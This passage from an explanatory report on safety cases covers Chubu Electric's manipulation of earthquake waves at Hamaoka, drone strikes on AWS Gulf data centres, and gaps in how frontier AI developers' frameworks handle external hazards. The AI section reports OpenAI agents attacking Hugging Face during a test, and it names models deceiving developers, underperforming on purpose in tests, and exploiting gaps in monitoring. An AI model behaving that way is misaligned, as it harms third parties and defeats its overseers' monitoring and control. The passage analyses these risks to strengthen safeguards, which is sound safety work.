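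By 2012 at the latest, the staff were making many sets of 20 simulations instead of one set. They might combine ten random versions of how the fault breaks with ten of the small waves it gives off, which made 100 sets. Each set had its own average and its own wave closest to that average, and the staff picked the set they wanted. The chosen wave satisfied the rule the company had described, since it was the closest to the average of its 20. The regulator didn't know about the other sets.

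The staff went further in 2018, after the regulator asked for harsher assumptions. On 11 May it told Chubu Electric to consider an earthquake on A-17, a fault beside the plant, and to assume that nearby faults start to break at a shallower depth than eight kilometres. The company changed the depth to five kilometres, which brings the source closer to the reactors. The staff ran the new sets and found no representative wave they considered suitable. They then put all the waves into a spreadsheet (2,000 if there were 100 sets), kept those that fitted under the design curve, and chose one. It was not the closest to the average of its set, so they replaced other waves in the set until it was.

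For earthquakes in which the plate boundary and a nearby fault slip together, the staff expected such strong shaking that they skipped the first practice. They kept waves that stayed within a limit, for example 1.1 times the design curve, and checked their choice with the engineers who design the plant's buildings and equipment to withstand earthquakes. Those engineers are supposed to show that the plant can withstand whatever shaking the hazard analysts give them, but here they had a say in what that shaking was.

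The regulator's request therefore had less effect than intended. Assuming a shallower fault made the simulated earthquake stronger, but the staff then looked for the weaker waves among the results.

Chubu Electric's *報告の概要* (2026), a summary of the March report, sorts the 225 cases by what the contractor's reports show.

| How staff chose the wave | Cases |
|---|---|
| Made many sets and picked one | 105 |
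| Picked the wave and built the other 19 around it | 3 |
| Contractor's reports do not show | 77 |
| Reused the random numbers of a related case | 40 |

In interviews, staff said they had used the second practice in 80 cases, which equals the three confirmed cases plus the 77 unclear ones. This may be a coincidence, but it suggests that most of the unclear cases belong in the second row.

Of the 40 cases in the last row, 37 took their random numbers from a case in one of the first two rows, so the selection made there carried over to them. Reusing the numbers is reasonable in itself, because engineers who want to know what happens when a fault releases more stress should change only the stress.

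### What selection does to an average

A simplified example shows how much this matters. Suppose that each simulation produces a single number, the strength of the shaking, and that the numbers follow a bell curve around the true average. The average of 20 random runs will typically miss the true average by

1/√20 ≈ 0.22 standard deviations

It is as likely to be too high as too low, so an operator who makes one set and uses it has no bias.

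If the operator makes 100 sets and keeps the one with the lowest average, that average will be too low. The lowest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. The set averages have a standard deviation 0.22 times that of single waves, so the lowest is about 0.56 single-wave standard deviations below the true mean. If the simulations scatter by 10% around their average, the representative wave is nearly 6% too weak. Making more sets lowers the result only a little further. Nuclear Engineering International reported that in some Hamaoka cases the selection involved nearly 30,000 data points. If those were single waves, they would make 1,500 sets, and the lowest average would be only about 0.75 single-wave standard deviations below the true mean.

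The second practice can skew the result more because the operator can choose every wave separately. From 2,000 waves, an operator could pick 20 whose average is about two standard deviations too low and whose scatter looks almost normal. If the scatter is again 10%, the result is 20% too weak. This would be harder with real waves, because the chosen waves would have to be weak in three directions and across many swaying speeds at once.

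These figures show only the possible effect of selection, because the company has not said that its staff always chose the weakest set. The staff wanted waves that fit the design curve, and in some cases they may have needed little selection to find them.

If the frequency of shaking on a site's hazard curve falls eightfold each time the strength doubles, a plant designed for shaking 20% too weak would experience shaking beyond its design about twice as often as estimated in its safety case.

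A reviewer who sees only the final 20 waves has little chance of noticing either practice, but could repeat the calculation with fresh random numbers. One repeat would not be enough, because two honest averages of 20 typically differ by about 0.32 standard deviations, so a gap of 0.56 might be chance. Ten repeats on ten different cases would be enough, because a real gap would still average about 0.56, while chance alone would typically produce an average gap of 0.1. The ten repeats would take 200 simulations, far fewer than the staff often ran for a single case.

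### How far the shaking was understated

Chubu Electric wrote in March that it could not yet establish how the selection had affected the results or what a proper calculation would give. The 1,200 gal figure came from the simpler method, which the selection did not affect. The staff influenced the simulated waves, and a wave well above the curve would have been a harder test for the design.

The A-17 fault gives the best indication of the size of the error. According to Kamisawa, the company's wave for that fault peaks at 996 gal north-south, 1,115 gal east-west and 535 gal vertically. The east-west peak is only 7% below the curve's 1,200 gal, and selection could easily account for a gap of that size. Kamisawa guesses that the staff wanted to keep the results from going far above 1,200 gal horizontally and 600 gal vertically, however pessimistic the assumptions.

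The company's description of its own procedure supports that guess. The company says its staff began building sets only after they had looked through the representative waves of many sets and found none suitable, and that they then searched for waves that fitted under the curve. If "suitable" meant fitting under the curve, then none of perhaps 100 sets had produced a representative wave that did. A single set made as the company had told the regulator would almost certainly have produced a wave above the curve too. The company gives 100 sets as an example and doesn't define "suitable", so the direction of the error is only inferred. The size of the error can't be inferred this way, because a wave can exceed the curve by 1% or by 50%.

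The effect of stronger shaking depends on the margin in the equipment. Kamisawa used the company's check for shaking of 800 gal to identify parts already loaded to at least two-thirds of their limit. If the load rose in proportion to the shaking, those parts would reach their limit by 1,200 gal, though Kamisawa concedes that it usually rises by less. If the earthquake wave used for the plant was understated, there would no longer be evidence that these parts would hold, although they would not necessarily fail.

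### Choices that nobody wrote down

The records at Hamaoka linked the safety claim to the chosen earthquake wave but did not show why staff had chosen it. Japan Today reported that the company had no written criteria for selecting representative waves. The contractor's reports left out the waves that staff had rejected, so even the company's investigators could not work out how staff had made the selection.

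The plant's quality rules required a written plan for each piece of work, setting out its requirements, steps and records. The nuclear civil engineering department was responsible for the design shaking but never wrote a plan for it. It gave the contractor instructions in meetings and by email instead of in a specification. A few people in the department reviewed each choice without recording the reasons for it. The company also exempted the design shaking from its controls on design work, reasoning that the shaking was an input to the design and not part of it.

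After the regulator complained in May 2018 that the company's documents lacked evidence, the department appointed experienced engineers from outside the earthquake team to check them. For a long time no company rule described this check, and the people who approved documents did not have to confirm that the team had answered the engineers' comments. The department's quality staff did not object to the missing plan. Internal auditors mostly checked whether people followed the rules, and the company now admits that they gave too little thought to possible fraud.

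The company's search for similar cases has the same weakness. For Unit 4, its staff compared about 44,000 pages of documents submitted to the regulator with the technical reports behind them, and read about 78,000 pages of those reports for improper instructions. They found no other cases, but they had left out the analysis of earthquake shaking until the other investigations were finished. Comparing two documents also can't reveal a selection that neither mentions. For 77 of the 225 earthquake cases, the contractor's reports alone could not show what the staff had done. The company accepts that some misconduct would not appear in the reports and may survey its employees.

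Kamisawa also argues that the regulator, having asked for changes, should at least have checked the data behind the company's answers. Twenty-one review meetings between 2015 and 2023 covered the design shaking, but the regulator did not ask for the contractor's reports until October 2025. In its defence, no reviewer can rerun every calculation in an application, and the company had given a false description of its method. Even without suspecting fraud, though, the regulator could have asked how many simulations the company had run. It could also have chosen the random numbers itself, leaving the staff with nothing to select.

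The argument-error formula of Ord and colleagues has to allow for this kind of failure. The flaws they describe are honest mistakes, and some of them will make a risk look too high, whereas a team that selects its results errs in the same direction every time. Using 225 cases instead of one gives no protection when the same few people choose the result for each, even though it looks more thorough.

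### Warnings inside the company

Staff in the department knew about the practice. In August 2018 one of them objected that the documents for the regulator did not explain how the staff chose the representative waves. Others repeated the point, questioned the practice of building sets, and argued that the documents should describe what the staff actually did. The company changed nothing, and five months after the first warning it gave the regulator the false description of its method. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) adds that whistleblowers raised concerns in 2019 and 2021 and that senior management dismissed them.

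According to The Japan News' *Japan’s Hamaoka Nuclear Plant May See New Screenings amid Data Fraud Scandal* (2026), a person outside the company reported the matter to the regulator in February 2025 through Japan's whistleblower protection system. The regulator interviewed this person and contacted the company on 15 May. They first met six days later, and staff then told the company's president that they could explain the matter on technical grounds. Three more meetings followed, and at the last, on 30 October, the regulator asked to see the original contractor's reports.

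Staff had kept up their account through five months of meetings, but the regulator's request for the originals exposed the practice in less than a month. In late November the nuclear civil engineers told the company's compliance office that the reports showed sets had been picked and that they had no reasonable explanation for it. A few days later they reported the second practice. The president learned of both on 2 December, the regulator on 18 December and the public on 5 January 2026.

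The outside tip worked where the warnings inside had failed because the people who received it had no stake in the restart and could demand documents. But it came at least 13 years after the practice began, more than six years after the first recorded warning, and after the regulator had approved the result. Very few people knew enough to raise the alarm, and an operator reduces that number further when it leaves such choices to a small team that keeps no records.

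### The investigations

The regulator's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, called the selection "a fabrication of screening data" two days after the disclosure, according to Jiji Press's *Japan NRA Blasts Chubu Electric over N-Plant Data Fraud* (2026). On 14 January the regulator paused its review, ordered inspections and gave the company until 31 March to report. In its report, the company confirmed both practices but named nobody and left an outside panel of lawyers to determine the causes.

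The regulator published its inspection results on 1 July. Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026) reported that inspectors found the company had kept almost no records when it set the design shaking. They also found that the company had rewritten data for 69 of the 225 cases after the questioning began in May 2025. The rewriting was worse than the original selection in one respect, because it damaged the little evidence that might have shown what a proper choice would have been. Yamanaka said he suspected a cover-up and ordered his staff to find out whether executives had taken part.

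The outside panel delivered its report on 11 September, and the company released it three days later. The panel found improper practices, including false explanations and concealment, in at least 208 of the 225 cases, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). The other 17 may also have involved such practices. In March the company had confirmed 108 cases directly from its contractor's reports.

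### Deadlines and consequences

The panel thought pressure to restart the plant early might have pushed the team working on the permit into wrongdoing. Senior managers had made an early restart a main business target, and they harshly reprimanded the team because the review was taking so long. ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026) reported that the panel did not directly link the president, Kingo Hayashi, or the chairman, Satoru Katsuno, to the manipulation.

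Kim's *Japan regulator to pause Chubu Electric nuclear power plant review pending report* says the company expected a restart to save it about 260 billion yen a year in purchased electricity, so each month of delay would cost it more than 20 billion yen. A stronger design wave could have meant months of new calculations and possibly new supports for pipes and equipment. But pressure over the restart can't fully explain the practice, which was under way by 2012, at least a year before Japan's new safety standards took effect and two years before the company applied to restart either reactor.

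When the company released the panel's report, it announced that it would withdraw both applications. Hayashi and Katsuno resigned at the end of September. The company wrote off 370 billion yen on its nuclear business in the first half of the financial year (dpa-AFX, *Chubu Electric Power Turns To H1 Loss, But Revenue Rises*, 2026). That equals about 17 months of the savings it had hoped for.

On 6 November the industry ministry ordered the company to improve its operations, and on 26 November the company submitted its plan. According to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026), the company also announced action against seven former executives. It asked Katsuno to return half of six months' pay, and a former head of nuclear civil engineering is to return half of two years' salary. It did not punish Hayashi, because it had not confirmed that he was directly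 involved. Hayashi had said in September that the company would apply again for both reactors once it had reformed. It will then have to recalculate the design shaking.

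## Drone strikes on cloud data centres in the Gulf

Chubu Electric had to defend its earthquake estimate to a regulator, while Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, describes on web pages for customers how its data centres would survive a disaster. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three AWS sites in the Gulf, and by September AWS had concluded that it could not recover some customers' data.

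Banks, delivery services and government offices rent computing and storage in the same few data centres, so one strike can disrupt all of them, although a wrecked data centre doesn't endanger its neighbours as a wrecked reactor can.

### The argument for separate zones

AWS groups its data centres into 39 regions and divides each region into at least three "availability zones". A zone is one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and network connections. A customer can run copies of a program in several zones, so that if one zone fails, the copies in the others keep running.

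The argument depends on the distance between zones. AWS's *Availability Zones* describes them as "meaningfully distant from each other, up to 60 miles (~100 km)". AWS says it designed them so that a shared disaster, such as a power cut, loss of water, severed fibre cables, an earthquake, a fire, a tornado or a flood, would not affect them simultaneously. In another guide, AWS claims more firmly that after a fire, tornado or flood "only a single Availability Zone would be affected".

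AWS can't move the zones much further apart without slowing its services. Many services store each piece of data in more than one zone before confirming the save, so every save has to wait for a signal to travel between zones and back. In Data Center Dynamics' *AWS infrastructure SVP criticizes how Azure and Google Cloud define availability regions*, Peter DeSantis of AWS says the target for that round trip is about one millisecond. Light travels about 200 kilometres through glass fibre in that time, so the cable between zones can be at most 100 kilometres long. DeSantis argued that more distance is always safer but brings "diminishing returns" after a handful of miles, and that the right distance varies from place to place.

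AWS's pages differ on how far apart its availability zones are. *Regions and Availability Zones* puts the zones "many kilometers" apart and all within 100 kilometres of one another. A security guide, *Achieve redundancy using multiple Availability Zones*, gives 100 kilometres as the distance itself, so a customer who read only that guide would mistake the maximum for the normal distance.

This is a design claim, not a formal safety case. AWS tells customers what the separation is for and roughly how large it is, but it doesn't estimate how often a disaster might reach two zones, give evidence for particular sites, or list the hazards it has set aside. Armed attack is not among its examples, but because they are only examples, a customer can't tell whether AWS considered attack and dismissed it or never considered it. AWS may have fuller analyses that it keeps private.

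### Why independence matters so much

Suppose that each of a region's three zones fails on average once in 1,000 years (10^-3 a year) and that the failures are independent. The chance that two particular zones both fail in the same year is 10^-3 × 10^-3, or 10^-6. There are three possible pairs, so the chance that some pair fails is about 3 × 10^-6. The chance that any two zones are down at once is lower, about 1.2 × 10^-7 a year if repairs take a week.

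Now add a single threat that knocks out two zones together once in 10,000 years. The yearly chance of losing two zones becomes

3 × 10^-6 + 10^-4 ≈ 1.03 × 10^-4

and the shared threat supplies 97% of it. Making every zone ten times more reliable would cut the first term a hundredfold but the total by only 3%. The independent sum would describe the region's risk fairly only if all the shared threats together were much rarer than once in 330,000 years.

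These figures are illustrative, but the same problem affects any argument from separation. The multiplied result is only as reliable as the claim that no single hazard can reach two zones. Distance supports that claim well for floods and fires, but it does little against weapons that can cross the Gulf, because they can usually reach every zone in an area 100 kilometres wide.

### What the drones did

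At about 12:30 UTC on 1 March, objects struck a data centre in one of the three zones of AWS's region in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and started a fire. Firefighters shut off the site's power, including its generators, according to AWS's public incident log, *Elevated API issues and Launch Failures* (2026). The backup power was therefore unavailable even though it had not malfunctioned.

For the rest of that day the region mostly worked as AWS had intended. Its main storage service ran normally, and AWS reported that the loss had not affected customers who ran their programs across several zones. However, the zones shared some weak points. Customers elsewhere in the region had trouble with the software that assigns network addresses, and new machines took longer to obtain because of a rush to the two remaining zones.

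A second UAE zone lost power about 17 and a half hours after the first strike, three minutes after AWS reported trouble at a zone in its Bahrain region. By then it was the morning of 2 March in the Gulf but still 1 March on the US Pacific coast, which is probably why some reports, including Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, date all the damage to 1 March. If each zone failed independently once in 1,000 years on average, the chance of losing another UAE zone so soon after the first would be about one in 250,000.

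The storage service began to fail once two of the three UAE zones were down, because AWS had designed it to survive the loss of only one. Customers could not start new machines anywhere in the region, though existing ones in the third zone kept running. About 36 hours after the first strike, AWS confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its UAE sites and that another drone had exploded close to its site in Bahrain. The strikes had damaged buildings and power supplies, and water from the firefighting had caused more damage.

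Its forecasts and advice changed as the damage became clearer.

| Date (2026) | AWS's forecast | Advice to customers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Several hours to recover | Use the other zones or another region |
| 2 March | At least a day | Restore UAE systems from backups in another region, ideally in Europe |
| 3 March | No firm date | Move all work out of the Middle East |
| 30 April | Several months | Move whatever is still accessible and restore the rest from backups |
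| 15 September | Some data beyond recovery | Get help from AWS in moving to other regions |

The advice on the first day treated the two other zones and another region as equally safe alternatives. That is reasonable after an ordinary fire, but an attacker who has hit one zone may hit another.

The immediate disruption was moderate. Tom's Hardware listed the ride-hailing and delivery company Careem and two payments firms among the businesses affected. Several large banks also had outages. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the damage to AWS had caused them.

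A second Bahrain zone failed in April and took the whole region offline. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore anything stored only in the Bahrain region or only in the first UAE zone. It said the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its services were designed to withstand. By then it also listed the third UAE zone, which had worked normally in early March, as affected.

Customers who had spread data across every zone of AWS's Bahrain region, as AWS recommends, still lost it if they had no copy elsewhere. AWS lets customers copy many kinds of data to other regions but doesn't do so automatically. Some customers may have been unable to copy theirs, because laws in some places require certain data to stay in the country and Bahrain has only one AWS region. In its notice *Impaired Cluster Operations*, the database supplier MongoDB warned customers that it had no way to recover data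 held only in Bahrain.

Separating the zones did help, though. At least four weeks passed between the loss of the first and second Bahrain zones, and AWS urged customers to leave throughout. Most did, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026). If the whole region had been in one building, they would have had no time to copy anything.

### Why attacks resist a frequency estimate

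The Uptime Institute, which rates data centres, called the March strikes the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider. An analyst a month earlier would have had no such attacks on record, like the analysts of extreme solar storms. If AWS's 39 regions had each run for ten years on average, adding half an event to the count of zero would give a rate of 0.5/390, or about 1.3 × 10^-3 per region per year. That rate would be the same for Ohio and Bahrain, so it would be too high for Ohio and, in a war, far too low for Bahrain.

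A longer record would not solve the problem, because an attacker chooses the target. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps said it struck the Bahrain site because AWS hosted US military work there. AWS declined to comment on this. If the claim is true, a Bahraini payments firm's risk depended partly on who else was using the same data centre, and the firm had no way to find that out.

The choice also depends on politics. At the end of March, Iran named 18 American companies as targets. Days later it threatened to attack Stargate UAE, a large AI computing site under construction in Abu Dhabi, if the United States attacked Iran's power plants (Thubron, 2026, *Iran threatens to "annihilate" Stargate AI data center*). An analyst could not have estimated the likelihood of such an attack from crash records or crater counts.

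Deliberate attack also undermines the usual method of multiplying a hazard's frequency by the probability of damage if it occurs, because an attacker may prefer a weak building, while a meteorite is no more likely to hit a weak building than a strong one. Strengthening a site can therefore reduce both the frequency of attack and the probability of damage, or divert the attack to a neighbouring site whose safety case assumed that no one would attack it.

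The frequency of losing two zones to war can still be roughly estimated. The Nuclear Energy Agency has observed that armed conflict recurs every few decades to every few centuries. If the host country has one war per century, and one such war in ten knocks out two zones, the frequency is 10^-3 a year, more than 300 times the three in a million from independent failures. Both inputs are guesses, but their product would have to be 300 times too high before independent failures mattered as much. The estimate is too crude to compare with a screening threshold of 10^-7, but it is enough to show that the analysis should include attacks.

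### Separate and secret

Nuclear regulators in Britain and the United States mostly avoid estimating how often attacks will happen. They deal with attacks separately from accidents, and partly in secret.

Defining an official threat lets engineers test whether a site could withstand a given attack, instead of estimating how often one will happen. Keeping the details secret makes sense because a published list of what a site can survive would help anyone planning to destroy it, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the official threat is severe enough.

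Cloud customers have no such arrangement, even in outline. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* pointed out that AWS's data centres have guards, fences, cameras and alarms, but that these are meant to stop intruders. AWS could keep its security analysis private and still tell customers on its public pages that separate zones are not meant to protect them in a war. This would not help an attacker, and a bank in Bahrain could have used the information when deciding whether to pay for copies abroad.

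### New plans for AI computing sites

AWS has stopped charging for some services in the two regions and is replacing equipment in the UAE. It has promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027. Aiven, which runs databases for other companies on AWS's machines, has stopped creating new services in both regions until AWS confirms they are stable.

The UAE may change its plans more drastically. It had intended to build a 5-gigawatt AI campus on a single 10-square-mile site in Abu Dhabi, with Stargate UAE as the first phase. Officials now expect to spread the computing over several sites around the country, according to four anonymous sources in Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Air defences and underground buildings are also under discussion. NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears* also lists jamming equipment,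 blast-resistant concrete, and extra backup power and cooling.

G42, the Emirati company leading the project, told Reuters that work was proceeding as planned and that it kept the details under continuous review. Construction of the first phase continues near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has already targeted. According to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the campus's capacity but had not signed a lease by mid-September. The delay may have causes other than the strikes.

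Spreading the sites out is a sensible response. A square campus of 10 square miles would be only about five kilometres across, so the original plan probably offered less separation than the AWS zone design that failed in March. Several sites would limit the loss from any one strike, but they would all be in the same country and exposed to the same war. Each would also need its own air defences, and computers that train a single AI model work best close together.

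Copies in another region saved most of AWS's customers, but at an AI site they would protect only the data, not the hardware. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE could hold roughly 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to an estimate that Thubron attributes to Reuters. A developer that lost those chips could restore its models from a backup abroad but would need to find somewhere else to run them.

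## What frontier AI developers write about external events

OpenAI's published framework leaves out earthquakes and wars without giving a reason. An AI developer could offer a fairly good one. A model can't act without powered computers, so a strike that destroys a data centre also stops any model running there. By contrast, a reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, and a livestock virus can survive the destruction of the building that held it. However, this reason doesn't cover events that damage the safeguards but leave the computers working, or that put the model in someone else's hands.

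### How safety cases reached AI

Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, began publishing safety frameworks in 2023. A framework is a policy for assessing and limiting the risks of all a company's models, while a safety case is an argument about the safety of one system. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that developers write both. The paper borrows the Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case and divides a case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope.

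The objectives set out what counts as safe enough. In the paper's illustrative example, a risk is unacceptable if the system has a yearly chance of 10^-7 or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. That is as strict as anything in the nuclear rules. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to state objectives in words, such as "does not pose unacceptable risk", and to move towards numbers as methods improve.

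The arguments in a safety case connect its evidence to its objectives. A developer can argue that the model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the model reliably behaves well, or that other AI systems have checked it. Buhl and colleagues think early cases will mostly use the first, the inability argument, because developers already test for dangerous abilities. The evidence would include the results of those tests, expert judgements and records of company procedures.

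A figure like 10^-7 per year would be hard to support with an inability argument. If one such argument in 100 is wrong, the figure holds only if a wrongly cleared model would cause such a disaster less than once in 100,000 years. Nobody has grounds to claim that about a model whose abilities the developer has misjudged.

External events matter most to a safety case's scope, the set of conditions under which its argument holds. In the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch, an AI assistant monitors how people use the model and reports suspected abuse to a member of staff. The paper discusses upgrades and wider access as changes of scope. But a power cut that stopped the assistant while the model kept running would also break the conditions, even though the model had not changed.

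### What the borrowing left out

Two years later, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), three researchers at the University of York, argued in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the AI field had adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. According to the paper, safety engineers normally start with the system and its setting, list the hazards, and log what they have done about each one. They reduce each risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Somebody then takes responsibility for the remaining risk. The work begins before the design and continues until the system is retired.

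AI researchers, by contrast, have mostly written about how to justify releasing a finished model. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not merely because its test flights succeeded. They also point out that if AI developers adopt none of the established techniques, the long use of safety cases in other industries is no reason to expect safety cases to work for AI.

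The criticism is fair for much of the field but a little harsh on Buhl and colleagues, who devote a page to keeping a safety case up to date from design to use. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that discussion and call it brief. They also concede that many quantitative methods from other industries will be hard to apply to AI, so they are not asking for the kind of risk assessment done for nuclear reactors.

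Feakins and colleagues' point about where to start matters for external hazards because the starting point affects which hazards get listed. An engineer who begins with the setting will soon think about the building, its power supply and its neighbours. A researcher who begins with the model's abilities will list things the model might do, which leaves out floods. At Yucca Mountain, DOE had to write down a reason for each hazard it dropped, but that rule doesn't cover hazards that were never listed. Feakins and colleagues' own worked example also leaves out external hazards. It covers two dangers that come from the model, which are deceiving its developers and helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction.

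### OpenAI's documents

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May, describes how the company complies with AI safety law in California and the European Union. An older policy, the Preparedness Framework, remains the basis of OpenAI's approach. The newer framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control over a model. It defines these as foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident.

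OpenAI's framework contains nothing on natural disasters, war, power failure or the loss of a data centre. OpenAI does not estimate how often such events might happen, explain why it omits them, or state that they are outside the framework's scope. The closest passages are about security. OpenAI encrypts the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of unreleased models, requires several people to approve access to them, and protects the buildings that host them with "access controls and inspections". It also aims to preserve the availability of its critical assets, which might cover recovery from a fire or a flood, though OpenAI does not elaborate.

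Two phrases in OpenAI's framework could cover external events. Its definition of risk includes harm from the "storage" of models as well as their use, so it could apply to the theft of weights from a damaged site. OpenAI also commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". The loss of a monitoring centre could be one such condition.

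OpenAI has since moved closer to safety cases in the traditional sense. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. It calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" because each new level of capability adds complexity, making the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this training, not the use of models inside or outside the company.

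*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI reviews the safety case for a training run. Someone from another team writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the safety case and estimates the risk independently, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders then review the case, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new problem might invalidate the safety case, the company starts a plan to pause all affected runs.

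By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases as a working process, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors them across most settings. It made these changes after a July incident in which its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. The incident is a good reason for OpenAI to concentrate on its models' behaviour, since no earthquake or flood has yet caused a model to escape control.

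### Is the omission reasonable?

OpenAI has not published an argument for leaving external events out of safety cases, so the arguments for and against doing so have to be based on how AI systems work.

The argument for setting aside rare external hazards depends on the conditional damage probability. If a meteorite destroys a data centre, the chance that the model inside then causes a catastrophe is close to zero. Other copies may be running elsewhere, but the impact does not make them more dangerous. The frequency of events that completely destroy a data centre therefore hardly matters, and a developer could dismiss them all in one sentence.

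Partial damage is harder to dismiss. During training, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes, which restrict what a model can reach, and on monitoring, because it can't yet be sure how the model will behave. An earthquake can't change a model's aims, but it can cut the monitoring link, keep staff away and leave the computers running on generators. Suppose such faults interrupt monitoring once in ten years while a model keeps working. The risk stays below the illustrative limit of 10^-7 a year only if the chance that the model uses an interruption to cause a disaster is less than one in a million. Today's models may meet that condition, but someone would have to argue that they do.

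Under OpenAI's September guidelines, a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, as 卜 reports. This protects against a disaster that prevents staff from responding, but not by itself against one that disables the monitoring system, since no alert would be sent. A better rule would let the run continue only while the monitor keeps sending a regular signal. Trains use similar "dead man's" switches, and the rule works for earthquakes, fires and software faults without anyone estimating how often they occur.

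Another danger is an emergency move. After the Gulf strikes, AWS told customers to move their work out of the region within days. A developer in the same position would have to copy its model weights quickly to a site that may lack the original's sealed-off network, guards and trained staff. Encryption protects the weights in transit, but the new site has to decrypt them to run the model. A developer can largely avoid the problem by choosing and checking a reserve site in advance, or by deciding to keep the model switched off until a suitable site is ready.

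Physical seizure is the most serious possibility, because the attacker wants the computers intact. Guards and inspections can stop a thief but not an army. Soldiers can do little with encrypted disks if they don't have the keys, but a running computer must hold usable weights in its memory, and captors can threaten staff. They would also get the model without the developer's monitoring and filters.

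A rough sum suggests how much the location matters. Assume that the host country has one war per century, that attackers capture the site intact in one such war in 100, and that they recover working weights one time in ten. The frequency of theft is then

10^-2 × 10^-2 × 10^-1 = 10^-5 a year

If one theft in 100 led to an event that killed 1,000 people, the result would be 10^-7 a year, the level Buhl and colleagues use as their example of an unacceptable risk. All four inputs are guesses. For a site in a country where war is 1,000 times rarer, the same calculation gives 10^-10, and a developer could dismiss seizure there with little risk of being wrong.

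A developer might also leave external hazards to the companies that run the data centres. That works only if those companies have dealt with them, and AWS did not state on its public pages whether it had planned for an armed attack. A data centre company also wants to keep its customers' services running, whereas the safety of a frontier model may depend on stopping the model.

OpenAI's framework can reasonably omit events that simply destroy a site, but not loss of monitoring, emergency moves or seizure. OpenAI could explain this in a paragraph without revealing anything useful to an attacker. The explanation would also be some of the easiest risk analysis in the framework, because there are frequency records for power cuts and earthquakes but hardly any for misbehaving models.

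### Acceptable risk in words

OpenAI assesses rare events of every kind mostly in qualitative terms. It says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from three of its four kinds of risk, but it gives no probabilities. It assigns models to tiers by what they can do. A model is in the top cyber tier, for instance, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI accepts the remaining risk when it is "within acceptable levels" after allowing for "appropriate safety margins", but it defines neither phrase numerically.

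Its one firm conservative rule is to treat a model as having crossed a threshold when that can't be ruled out. This puts the burden of proof in the right place, but it determines only which safeguards a model needs, not how much risk remains once they are working.

OpenAI also has something like a screening rule for dangerous abilities. It wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it tracks an ability if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and instantaneous or irremediable. A nuclear analyst would find "measurable" an odd criterion, since a severe risk can fail it simply because nobody knows how to measure it. However, OpenAI put several such risks, including models that deliberately underperform in tests, into a research category until it had better methods.

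The best comparison of the companies' frameworks is by SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI risk management. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The table gives a selection.

| What was scored | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 | Google DeepMind | Median of the 12 | Best company on each criterion |
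|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 17% | 22% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 21% | 28% | 18% | 21% | 17% | 28% |
| Treating risks | 41% | 38% | 24% | 27% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 38% | 11% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 24% | 20% | 18% | 51% |

The last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every point. Even that company would get only 28% for analysing risks, which includes deciding how much risk to accept. No company states its tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. In one of the policies that Stelling and colleagues rated, OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't state what probability of such harm it would accept. Google DeepMind attaches no acceptance criteria to its thresholds for misaligned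 models, because it regards those thresholds as exploratory.

The scores measure what the companies promise in writing, so a careful company that publishes little is rated poorly. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework. The ratings are dated, because in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy they cover, and OpenAI's newer framework came out after the scoring ended.

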